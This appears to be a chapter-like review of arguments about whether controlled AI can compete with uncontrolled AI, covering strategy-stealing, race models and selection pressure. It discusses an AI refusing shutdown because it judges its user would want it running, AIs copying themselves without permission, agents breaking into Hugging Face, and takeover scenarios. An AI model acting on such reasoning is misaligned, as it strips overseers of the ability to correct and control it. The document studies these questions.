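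### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano suggests in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that we assume by default that the larger side can match anything the other side does. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future".

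Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for. Money, land and computers are flexible, but a machine that can only make paperclips isn't. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the very long run. An AI that wants only paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, already knows what it wants and can commit its resources from the start. The assumption implies that people lose little by keeping their options open.

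In strategy stealing, a term from game theory, the controlled AI searches for good plans in the same way as its rival, without any theft or spying. If the best plan is to buy cheap land near power stations, both will find it, and the only difference is who gets the profits.

The main argument for the assumption comes from a theorem that the researcher Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed prize among the players. The rules treat everyone alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. For any whole number *k* greater than 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, provided it knows how the other players choose their actions.

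When *k* = 100, the coalition has 99% of the players and its rival has 1%. In the proof, the coalition divides itself into 99 groups, each the size of the rival, and each group chooses its actions by the rival's method. All 100 groups are then the same size and use the same method under rules that favour nobody, so each can expect 1% of the prize and the coalition can expect 99%. The groups act independently, so the coalition needs no better coordination than the rival has internally.

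The theorem guarantees a large majority only its proportional share. A smaller majority may get less. A commenter pointed out that in some of these games, a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. Taylor also warned that in the real world the right action depends on an agent's circumstances. A plan to build a data centre beside a particular river is no use to somebody on another continent, so the majority would have to copy the rival's way of making plans.

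If the assumption held, people could tolerate a small uncontrolled rival. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would end up with about 1% of the long-run future, which would be a loss but not a disaster. Nobody would need a singleton to hunt down every uncontrolled AI. Safety researchers would also have an easier goal, because a controlled AI would only have to gather resources as well as an uncontrolled one of the same size.

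Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. But he wasn't sure how the world would get into that position. He worried instead about scenarios in which people deploy AI without solving alignment. In those, he expected unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. In a poll attached to the post, 23 readers estimated the probability that this conclusion is right. Their median answer was 28%, and only four put it above 50%. Kokotajlo, who distinguished the three kinds of competitiveness, gave 21%. These readers chose to answer, so the poll shows only that people who know the argument well are often unconvinced by it.

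### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and says how much each worries him. Some have little to do with control, such as the tendency of human values to change between generations. He considers alignment the most important. If every very smart AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy only for people who wanted paperclips.

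People are also fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people couldn't threaten it in the same way because it can't fall ill. But the AI would have other weaknesses, such as its dependence on power stations and chip factories, and these might be worse. Christiano thinks that, as a last resort, people could put themselves in storage and have their AI revive them later. Most people would hate this, but he thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary.

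A rival could manipulate people instead of attacking them physically. If an AI does whatever its user wants, the rival can redirect it by changing what the user wants. The user could talk to others only in a carefully controlled setting, but Christiano notes that people may find it much harder to give up contact with one another than to avoid physical danger. He is more worried that some ideas are easier to spread than others, because this could do harm before powerful AI exists. For example, it might be easier to persuade people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to persuade them of something subtler and better.

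Threats can also give a minority more than its share. Suppose 1% of powerful agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't copy the threat, since they already have nearly everything and would only be threatening to destroy their own share. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed prize. Christiano had no firm view of how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal.

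Christiano was less worried about recklessness. An agent that doesn't mind a small chance of human extinction could use a profitable but dangerous technology that careful people have to avoid. Christiano thought this was probably not a major problem, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident, but he warned that this could change as technology advances. When the computer engineer Wei Dai added that some people might want to kill everybody, for instance to end suffering, Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage too.

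AIs may find it easier than people to work together. Several AIs with simple, explicit goals could write down a compromise and pursue it together, while people argued about how to share what they produced. Christiano expected people to find adequate solutions. For example, ten groups that each control 1% of the world's resources could run a lottery in which the winner directs all 10%. Each group's expected share would stay the same, and one group would control the combined resources.

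Finally, people want things besides influence over the distant future. If the AI invests all of its 1% in the future and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment. People may also have scruples about how they get resources. A company that won't steal trade secrets can lose to one that will, and Christiano accepts that strong scruples like this probably do break the assumption unless the majority agrees to crush anyone without them. He expected such preferences to make little difference overall, because most of what people want is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he wasn't confident.

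Many of these weaknesses would exist without human control. A plague would also be an effective threat against a friendly AI that acted on its own judgement, because that AI would want to keep people alive. But human control does give a clever opponent an extra target for persuasion. An AI that takes orders is only as hard to manipulate as the people who give them, whereas an AI with fixed good values of its own wouldn't change course if somebody fooled its owner.

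### Must an obedient AI repeat its user's mistakes?

Dai raised a more general problem in an exchange with Christiano. People make mistakes in pursuing their own goals, and a corrigible AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than an AI that understands what its user ultimately wants and pursues it with superhuman skill. The gap will be wider if hostile AIs are looking for human errors to exploit. People may also be unable to recognise that the best strategies are worth copying.

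Suppose the battery company's AI proposes buying a small chemicals firm whose patents every battery maker will need in ten years. The managers refuse because they can't see the point. An uncontrolled competitor buys the firm without asking anyone.

Christiano answered that he didn't have such narrow preferences in mind. He said the user of a corrigible AI wants something more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits", or simply "gain influence that I can use later". An AI serving this wish would look for resources as good as its rival's. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow preferences when arguing that such an AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrower designs in his earlier writing were mostly steps in training an AI rather than the AI people would finally use.

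He then specified that corrigibility is about users' short-term preferences *on reflection*, meaning roughly what they would want to happen in the near future if they had thought it through properly. These preferences include staying informed, staying in control and gaining useful resources. An AI can't learn them just from what users say, because users may want to stay in control without being able to tell whether they still are.

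Dai replied that such an AI might not accept shutdown. If it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection prefer it to keep running, it would resist when the user tried to shut it down. That breaks the first of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility. Christiano agreed that people might on reflection prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. He expected that an AI that was well-calibrated and understood people would be right on average when it refused correction. But he added that developers might still want to enforce corrigibility in every case, to be safe.

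Enforcement would bring back part of Dai's original problem. If the managers can always stop the AI, they can also stop it by mistake, for example the day before it buys the chemicals firm. But letting the AI overrule them whenever it thinks they are mistaken would take away a basic part of their control.

Dai also asked what would happen if the user failed to see that some resource was valuable. Christiano had already said that even an AI that knew nothing about its user's aims could look for resources that help with many different long-term goals. He added that a user who expected the rival's resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather the same ones. Dai replied that someone playing chess against a superhuman program may know that the program is getting the better position but not know what to do about it, and that the only remedy is to let another program choose every move.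 Christiano did not respond to this example.

He also didn't explain how an AI would find out what people want on reflection, or how its operators could tell an honest conclusion from a convenient one. Dai pointed out that the AI would have to learn the right way to reflect, whose reflection to follow, and that its user wants to be able to correct it. Christiano accepted that the main way the plan could fail is that the AI isn't trying to do the right thing.

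Dai didn't show how much a corrigible AI would lose. A chess player who lets a program choose every move can still resign or stop the program. The managers might also approve a purchase they don't understand if other AI systems they trust have checked the reasoning. Dai himself had distinguished plans that a person can understand from plans that a person can only evaluate with help. The disagreement depends partly on whether such checks work. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, such checks usually failed against a much stronger opponent.

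### Goals that put their owner at a disadvantage

Suppose engineers solved these problems and could point an AI at any goal at no extra cost. In a 2025 public talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good goals might still lose because of what they contain. If a company's owner forbids lying to customers, a perfectly aligned AI won't lie to them, and a competitor's AI that does may win their business. Alignment research can't remove this disadvantage, since the owner doesn't want an AI that lies. An autonomous AI with the same scruples would have the same disadvantage, so control doesn't cause it.

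Carlsmith also distinguishes human labour from human values. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith is confident that people will eventually be unable to compete with AI as workers. Human values could still compete if highly capable AI worked on people's behalf, and he examines this possibility.

Some contests leave everybody worse off. In an arms race, each country builds weapons because the other does, although both would rather spend the money on something else. Two civilisations might also race to settle space and burn much of what they find as fuel. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of resources. If they race, they burn 40 and get 30 each. If they agree to go slowly, they get 50 each. Even an AI that only wants paperclips should accept that deal, because it would end up with more paperclips. The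 agreement may be hard to enforce, but both sides want it to work.

One side might want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls such agents locusts, though he came to regret the label as prejudicial. When locusts reach a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even paperclips, would refuse to burn it and would fall behind. The locusts would gain nothing from an agreement to go slowly, because they want the burning that the other side regards as waste. They would enjoy an arms race for the same reason. The two sides might still agree on a border if the locusts expected a war to leave them with less to consume, but the locusts would then consume everything on their side of it.

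The strategy-stealing assumption fails in this example because people could copy the locusts' strategy only by destroying what they wanted to keep. It fails even though the locusts don't have better engineers or smarter AI.

Carlsmith admits that he makes his argument easier by picking, from all possible goals, one that wins. Nobody knows whether burning a galaxy would make anyone faster, and there may be no single ranking of agents by competitiveness. In his example, whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land. But in less exotic cases, an agent could have an advantage because it doesn't stop to consider whether its plan will cause suffering, or because it has no vulnerable humans to protect.

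The obvious remedy is to prevent people from creating locust-like agents, or to stop such agents before they become powerful. That could mean limits on reproduction, weapons or settling space, imposed by an authority strong enough to enforce them. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because it could become tyrannical or end growth and discovery. He also thinks a world of locusts might contain something of value, since they would need great intelligence to build their ships and might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on this kind of competition.

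### Would selection favour the least controlled?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition could produce selfish AIs even if nobody sets out to build them. An AI is "selfish" in this sense if it behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions.

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, so it can happen without genes. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt AIs to different jobs, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. A variant that spread just 5% faster than its competitors in each generation would grow from 1% of all AIs to half in about 94 generations, and a generation of AIs could be far shorter than a human one.

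Hendrycks thinks selection will favour AIs with weaker limits. He compares an AI told never to break the law with an AI told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that helps it. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a whole company depends on it, will also tend to outlast one that is easy to replace. He predicts that human checks will disappear too, as months pass without an error and managers decide that checking wastes money.

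He finds an early sign of this in the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and became far more capable, but their makers understood them less well. This is good evidence that developers will give up some understanding for performance, but weaker evidence that they will accept an AI that disobeys them.

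Having more options also helps an AI only if it uses them well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gained options their operators had tried to block, and the episode harmed OpenAI far more than it helped. An owner who had to pay for all such damage would prefer an AI with firmer limits, but many owners wouldn't have to pay for all of it.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Hendrycks's three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people decide which dogs reproduce and tend not to breed from those that bite. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when no intelligent being does the selecting. Companies still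 decide which AIs to develop and release, so AI is domesticated in the same sense as dogs.

Competition needn't erode safety either. Flying became much safer while airlines were competing for customers, partly because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security and led to expensive settlements. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has more uses and its makers understand it less well. They also warn that a domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army could breed AI to be lethal, as some people breed dogs to fight.

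HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises why two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher consider animal breeding a poor guide to AI. Farmers have mostly selected for traits that don't affect their control over the animals. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep behind a fence. AI companies select for intelligence, which could help an AI deceive them and escape. Unless control over copying is perfect, selection will also favour whatever evades it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

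Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge a complicated AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say the ability could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

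In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders, too, chose animals by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He doubts that current AIs have any drives of their own. But he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents into the wild, and expects people to need obedient AIs to hunt down any that get loose.

The two sides therefore agree that the danger depends greatly on who controls copying. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), also by Boudry, notes that Müller and colleagues themselves distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AIs' reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Even after the escapes of 2026, people decided which models to train and release. So for now, the selection argument applies mainly to the choices of owners and customers. They could plausibly favour AIs that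 make money by harming somebody else, such as a pricing agent that quietly colludes with competitors. Such an AI can still be under its owner's control.

Superintelligence might make selection less important. Boudry and Friederich ask why an AI far smarter than people would leave its successors to blind selection when it could design them itself. But designing successors that reliably keep the same goals takes effort, and Carlsmith points out that an agent can save that effort if it doesn't care what its successors want. So selection could still favour such indifference wherever many AIs compete.

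### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

A majority doesn't have to match everything a minority does. Christiano ends his post by noting that a large human coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad. Honest people lock their doors and pay for police to protect themselves from burglars. People with 99% of the world's resources could likewise refuse to trade with an uncontrolled AI, cut off its electricity or seize its computers.

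This is a good answer to many of the failures on Christiano's list. A majority could ban a reckless technology, punish a company that steals, or shut down a locust-like agent while it was still small. The approach requires enough countries and companies to agree and to find the rival in time, but it doesn't require a single world government. It works less well against threats, because if the rival already has a plague ready, attacking its computers could prompt it to release the plague.

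Whoever has the majority has the power to stop others. Taylor illustrates this with a game in which players choose one of many options and only those who pick the most popular one share the prize. A coalition with more than half the players can pick an option at random and have every member choose it. With 1,000 options, the outsiders can expect no more than 0.1% of the prize between them, even if they make up 49% of the players. Today people would be the coalition. If uncontrolled AIs held most of the world's resources and worked together, they could exclude people in the same way.

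People who failed to stop a rival early might still hold it off. If defending territory is much easier than taking it, locusts could overrun empty space but not places others had already settled. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed, without a calculation, that defence was perhaps 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was surprised by how often people confidently told him that defence would win.

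The same commenter described two dangers that could be as serious as locusts. One is a race to launch the first space probes, which might favour those who didn't stop to think about what they wanted. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a different state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, people couldn't protect themselves with strong defences around their own territory and would have to police everybody else's as well.

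## When would a small handicap decide who wins?

A majority that can police its rivals can be slower than they are without losing. Even without that power, a careful side that is slower or less efficient may not lose. The result depends on how far ahead it starts, how long the contest lasts and which abilities decide it. The argument's fifth premise, that competition turns the handicap of control into lost power, omits these factors.

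### Three kinds of contest

Kokotajlo imagines three futures, which he doesn't present as the most likely. In the one he calls FOOM, an AI in a single laboratory becomes much better and cheaper very quickly once it crosses some level of ability. Its owner then has enough power to dominate everyone else. Arriving first is nearly all that matters, so a project would lose if its system were twice as capable at half the price but arrived 100 days later. An expensive method of control needn't be a problem, because a project this close to success will probably attract plenty of investment.

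In a gradual economic takeover, growth speeds up over several decades until billions of AI agents dominate the economy, and nobody holds most of the power. The most popular AI designs shape the future, so quality and cost matter. A design that arrives a year late can still spread.

The final conflict starts from the same economy, but powerful factions spend almost a decade competing through propaganda and shifting alliances. A faction with better strategy can beat a richer one, so leaders need the most capable AI advisers and will pay high prices for them.

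A safeguard can therefore be ruinous in one of these futures and harmless in another. Six weeks of extra testing could lose a developer the race in FOOM but would hardly matter in a gradual takeover. Monitoring that adds 20% to an AI's computing costs matters most where customers compare prices for decades. Kokotajlo suspects that an AI trained to avoid large effects on the world could compete in ordinary business but would be of little use to a leader in the final conflict.

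Small differences in cost and quality matter most in long contests, because they have time to outweigh luck. A very short contest is also dangerous, because it may leave no time to align any AI. Kokotajlo therefore hopes for a contest of medium length. He also thinks the advantage an AI gains from cutting ethical corners may be so small that it matters only in extremely intense competition.

### How long a head start lasts

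A simple growth model illustrates how slowly a small handicap can erase a lead, though it is not a forecast. The careful side starts with *R* times the rival's resources, both sides reinvest what they earn, and the careful side grows a fraction *t* more slowly. While the rival doubles *n* times, the careful side doubles (1 − *t*)*n* times, so its advantage shrinks from *R* to *R*/2^(*tn*). The rival catches up when 2^(*tn*) = *R*, which takes it log₂(*R*)/*t* doublings. The table shows the result for *R* = 4.

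| Handicap | Rival's doublings until it draws level | If a doubling takes 30 years | If it takes 1 year | If it takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 6,000 years | 200 years | 17 years |
| 10% | 20 | 600 years | 20 years | 20 months |
| 50% | 4 | 120 years | 4 years | 4 months |

According to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, but labour and physical infrastructure could plausibly double in weeks eventually. A 10% handicap that is negligible at the recent pace would be urgent if doubling took weeks.

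A bigger head start helps surprisingly little. If the careful side starts 16 times as large as its rival instead of four times, the rival takes only twice as long to catch up. Halving the handicap would add the same delay with only the fourfold lead. The rival also hasn't won when it catches up, since with a 10% handicap it must double another ten times to become twice as large as the careful side.

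AI developers usually measure their leads in months. A developer that is *L* months ahead and moves a fraction *t* slower than its rival loses *t* months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts *L*/*t* months. At 20% slower, a six-month lead lasts 30 months. The developer could instead save that lead for the period when safety needs the most work, which Cotton-Barratt expects to be mild to moderate superintelligence, and then run at half its rival's speed for a year.

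How much a developer slows down depends on where it gets the resources for safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main version of the model, the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the computing it gets. Moving a fifth of that computing to safety therefore cuts the pace to 89% of its former level. A six-month lead then lasts nearly five years, instead of the 30 months it would last if the pace also fell by a fifth.

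Taking the computing from customers needn't slow capability research. In a scenario where full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that giving up about two months' worth of customer service, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. These figures depend on assumed risks, and Gan also assumes that the company's total computing grows at the same rate whatever its customers pay. A real company that served fewer customers might have less money for chips and fall behind later.

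### Jumps, theft and accelerating growth

Both formulas assume smooth progress. If a rival discovers a method that triples its AI's ability overnight, a six-month lead can disappear the same day. A jump can also help the careful side if it comes early enough. For example, suppose whoever first reaches a certain level of ability wins everything. A developer with a six-month lead that takes 20% longer to make the same progress wins only if the rival needs less than 30 months to reach that level.

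The formulas also assume that nobody steals or copies anything. Someone who steals a careful developer's model gets all the benefit of its research and can remove the controls. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Forethought considers copying the best reason to doubt that one country could. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, the announcement alone, with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made such systems much easier to reproduce. A commenter on a forum version of the essay expects leaks to decline once AI systems replace human researchers, because no human would then know the secrets, but this assumes that the AI systems themselves don't leak them.

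Copying helps whichever developer is behind, and that can be the careful one. A developer that has used up its lead on safety can stay close behind a reckless rival by copying it, provided that it can survive coming second.

Accelerating growth changes the result more fundamentally. Forethought argues that advanced AI would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so bigger economies would also grow faster. In its simplest equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. With a handicap added to that equation, the careful side pulls ahead for good if *R*(1 − *t*) is greater than 1 and falls behind for good if it is less, where *R* is its starting resources divided by the rival's and *t* is the handicap. If it starts with four times the rival's resources, it pulls ahead despite any handicap below 75%. If it starts only 5% larger, a 5% handicap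 is enough to make it lose.

If growth is steady, a handicapped side always falls behind eventually, however large it is at the start. A large lead can protect it permanently if growth accelerates, and a small handicap then decides who wins only when the two sides start almost level. Drexler similarly expects that steeply accelerating progress could open wide gaps between groups if each kept its research tools to itself.

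Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and would also have to stop others from copying its technology. So a careful country could make up for a handicap by choosing its trading partners well.

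### Two models of a race

Developers might also respond to a handicap by cutting safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

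A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The table applies their formulas to the case μ = 1, where dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible lead in capability.

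| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and greater enmity between them raise the risk in all these cases. The risk is lower when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut safety. Without that knowledge, it can only choose a level of safety that makes sense on average.

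*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that each buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the computing used for performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* = *AX*ₛ^α*p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is the computing used for safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the competitor is at safety and performance, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to more computing. A large θ means more powerful systems are much harder to make safe, which is the safety tax in this model.

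Whether cheaper computing makes the race safer depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues found that making computing more expensive for identical competitors improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both one half, so safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing spent on them. If θ is 2 and a competitor doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of safety fall by 29%. If θ is one half, they rise by 19%.

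In the model, giving one competitor sufficiently cheap computing can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, because its rivals effectively drop out and it can spend heavily on safety. A small advantage can instead make a disaster more likely. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that competitors who are slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. For the same reason, subsidising a somewhat more safety-conscious developer can raise the risk. These results are patterns found by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and they have not been proved to hold in general. The result about very cheap computing also assumes that the winner gets a fixed prize. A company that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might use the advantage to move faster.

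### Being tempted is not the same as losing

In both models, rivalry tempts developers to cut safety. This is different from showing that a developer who refuses to cut it will lose, though people often take it as evidence for that. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting safety often doesn't change who wins. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams cut safety by the same amount and have an equal chance of winning. When teams know their own capabilities or everyone's, the most capable team always wins, but its AI is less safe than it would have been without competition.

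In this model, a team with a small lead could lose if it refused to cut safety. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), and everyone knows that one is ahead by 0.25. In equilibrium, the leader lowers its safety to 0.25 and wins, with a 75% chance of disaster. If it insisted on full safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.75, and would have no reason to go lower. The leader would lose, but the chance of disaster would fall to about 25%. With a lead of 1 or more, it could keep full safety and still win.

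A small handicap hurts the careful side less in Jensen and colleagues' model, because a competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If the careful side performs at 90 and its rival at 100, its chance of winning is 90/190, or 47%. In the earlier model, it would certainly lose. Neither rule comes from data. A patent race may work more like the earlier model, and a market with many customers may work more like Jensen and colleagues' model.

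The size of the handicap is also an assumption. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) simulates a race in which companies that develop AI unsafely advance 1.5 steps per round and careful ones advance 1. Such games can show what people or AI systems do when carelessness is faster, but they can't show whether it is faster in real AI development.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In this model, *g* is the threshold's speed as a share of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that both start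 at the threshold can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing by both firms is not an equilibrium. Between these two values, the firms could settle into either a permanent slowdown or constant racing.

In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5% less than by racing, so it races, although both firms would earn more if both slowed down. At higher risk, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because it would lose more from a disaster than from letting its rival gain on it. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

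These firms care only about profit, and neither can speed up safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can be dangerous, but the teams in their model make a single choice and can't respond to one another. Since real developers can respond, openness about progress probably helps more than that model suggests.

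Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can either pause or race with a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the states are close and don't fear a catastrophe enough, both race. But if one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause even if the other races, because it will probably win anyway and has a lot to lose from a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". Pausing handicaps the leader by giving the weaker state a chance to overtake it, but a rational leader accepts that handicap in this case.

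### What can make up for a handicap

A careful side with more resources can put some of them into safety and still have more left than its rival. In the growth model, a large enough advantage gives it centuries if growth is slow. But resources can't always make up for a late start, and in FOOM the richer project loses if it is late. An advantage large enough to worry a rival but too small to discourage it may also make the rival more reckless, as in Jensen and colleagues' model.

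A careful side can also survive with fewer resources than its rival if defending is easier than attacking. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win. The careful side is then safe while it holds more than a quarter of all resources. If it starts level with its rival and has a 10% handicap, the rival must double its resources about 16 times to push it below that share. If an attacker needs only a third of the defender's resources, the careful side is vulnerable from the start, with or without a handicap. A small handicap decides such a conflict only when the two sides are already close to the point at which an attack succeeds.

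The balance between attack and defence depends on the kind of attack. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), thinks that defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, but suspects that a superintelligence that had finished improving itself would be very good at breaking into its competitors' computers. Millidge finds the balance hard to judge for biological weapons. The attacker probably has to work in secret, while the defenders can work openly with AI that is only slightly weaker. But a defence that stops 99 engineered plagues may still fail against the hundredth. A good defence also doesn't help a side whose rival slowly outgrows it without ever attacking.

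Less controlled systems can also harm their owners. Suppose a reckless developer moves 10% faster than a careful one, and so gains about five weeks a year. A two-week pause like the one OpenAI took in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in would cancel about two-fifths of that lead, and an accident that stopped all work for six weeks would more than cancel it.

The danger may have to be very large to deter a developer from being careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two careful companies expect 59 points each. A company that turns careless against a careful rival expects 121.6 points if it avoids a serious setback and nothing if it doesn't, so it gains by turning careless unless the chance of a setback is at least 51.5%. A company that stays careful against a careless rival expects only 5.4 points,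 so it does better by turning careless too unless the chance of a setback exceeds 92%.

A careful side with many reckless rivals might not be safe even if each rival is likely to destroy itself. If ten reckless projects each have a 90% chance of wrecking themselves, and their fates are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A project's failure may also harm others. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster hits everybody, so a rival's recklessness doesn't help the careful side.

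Rules that bind every developer remove the handicap. Axios described the companies' present position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that is right, a rule needs penalties large enough to make racing the worse choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, however, each firm would rather slow down if it could count on the other to do the same, so good inspections might be nearly enough to make the rule work.

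The best argument against relying on rules is that anyone who breaks them in secret gains an advantage. If everyone else obeys and works at half speed, a hidden project that starts a year behind and runs at full speed catches up in two years. Inspectors would have those two years to find it, or less time if the project stole a model and more if it could get only a small share of the world's chips.

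### Does a handicap make a singleton necessary?

A singleton could enforce such rules everywhere. But even if careful developers would lose an unrestrained contest, control would require a singleton only if no coalition without a monopoly on power could restrain uncontrolled rivals.

Bostrom gives this premise some support, because he argues that independent powers may be unable to end arms races by themselves. He also thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. People have formed ever larger groups, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, and better surveillance or reliable lie detection could make the next step easier. A group with a decisive lead in AI could also create a singleton alone by preventing others from catching up.

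This case is stronger because coalitions can be hard to hold together. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the winners from doing the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may not trust the coalition enough to give up their own uncontrolled AI. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together.

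Millidge gives the best case on the other side, using the example of strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can resist, but human opponents see this coming and combine against the leader. Likewise, the first very powerful AI might be able to beat any one competitor but not several at once. To overcome them together, it would have to double its ability in much less time than they needed to catch up. Millidge doubted that it could, because training a successor took three to six months and competitors were often only months behind. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which weakens this point but doesn't overturn it.

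Millidge also thinks that a society of AI systems could contain a single rogue if enough of the systems were aligned and attacking wasn't much easier than defending. But coalitions in strategy games form against the strongest player, and an uncontrolled AI needn't be the strongest. A coalition might even welcome one as an ally. Millidge accepts that competition could gradually make all the systems less aligned, so the argument shows how the world could avoid a singleton but doesn't show that control would survive.

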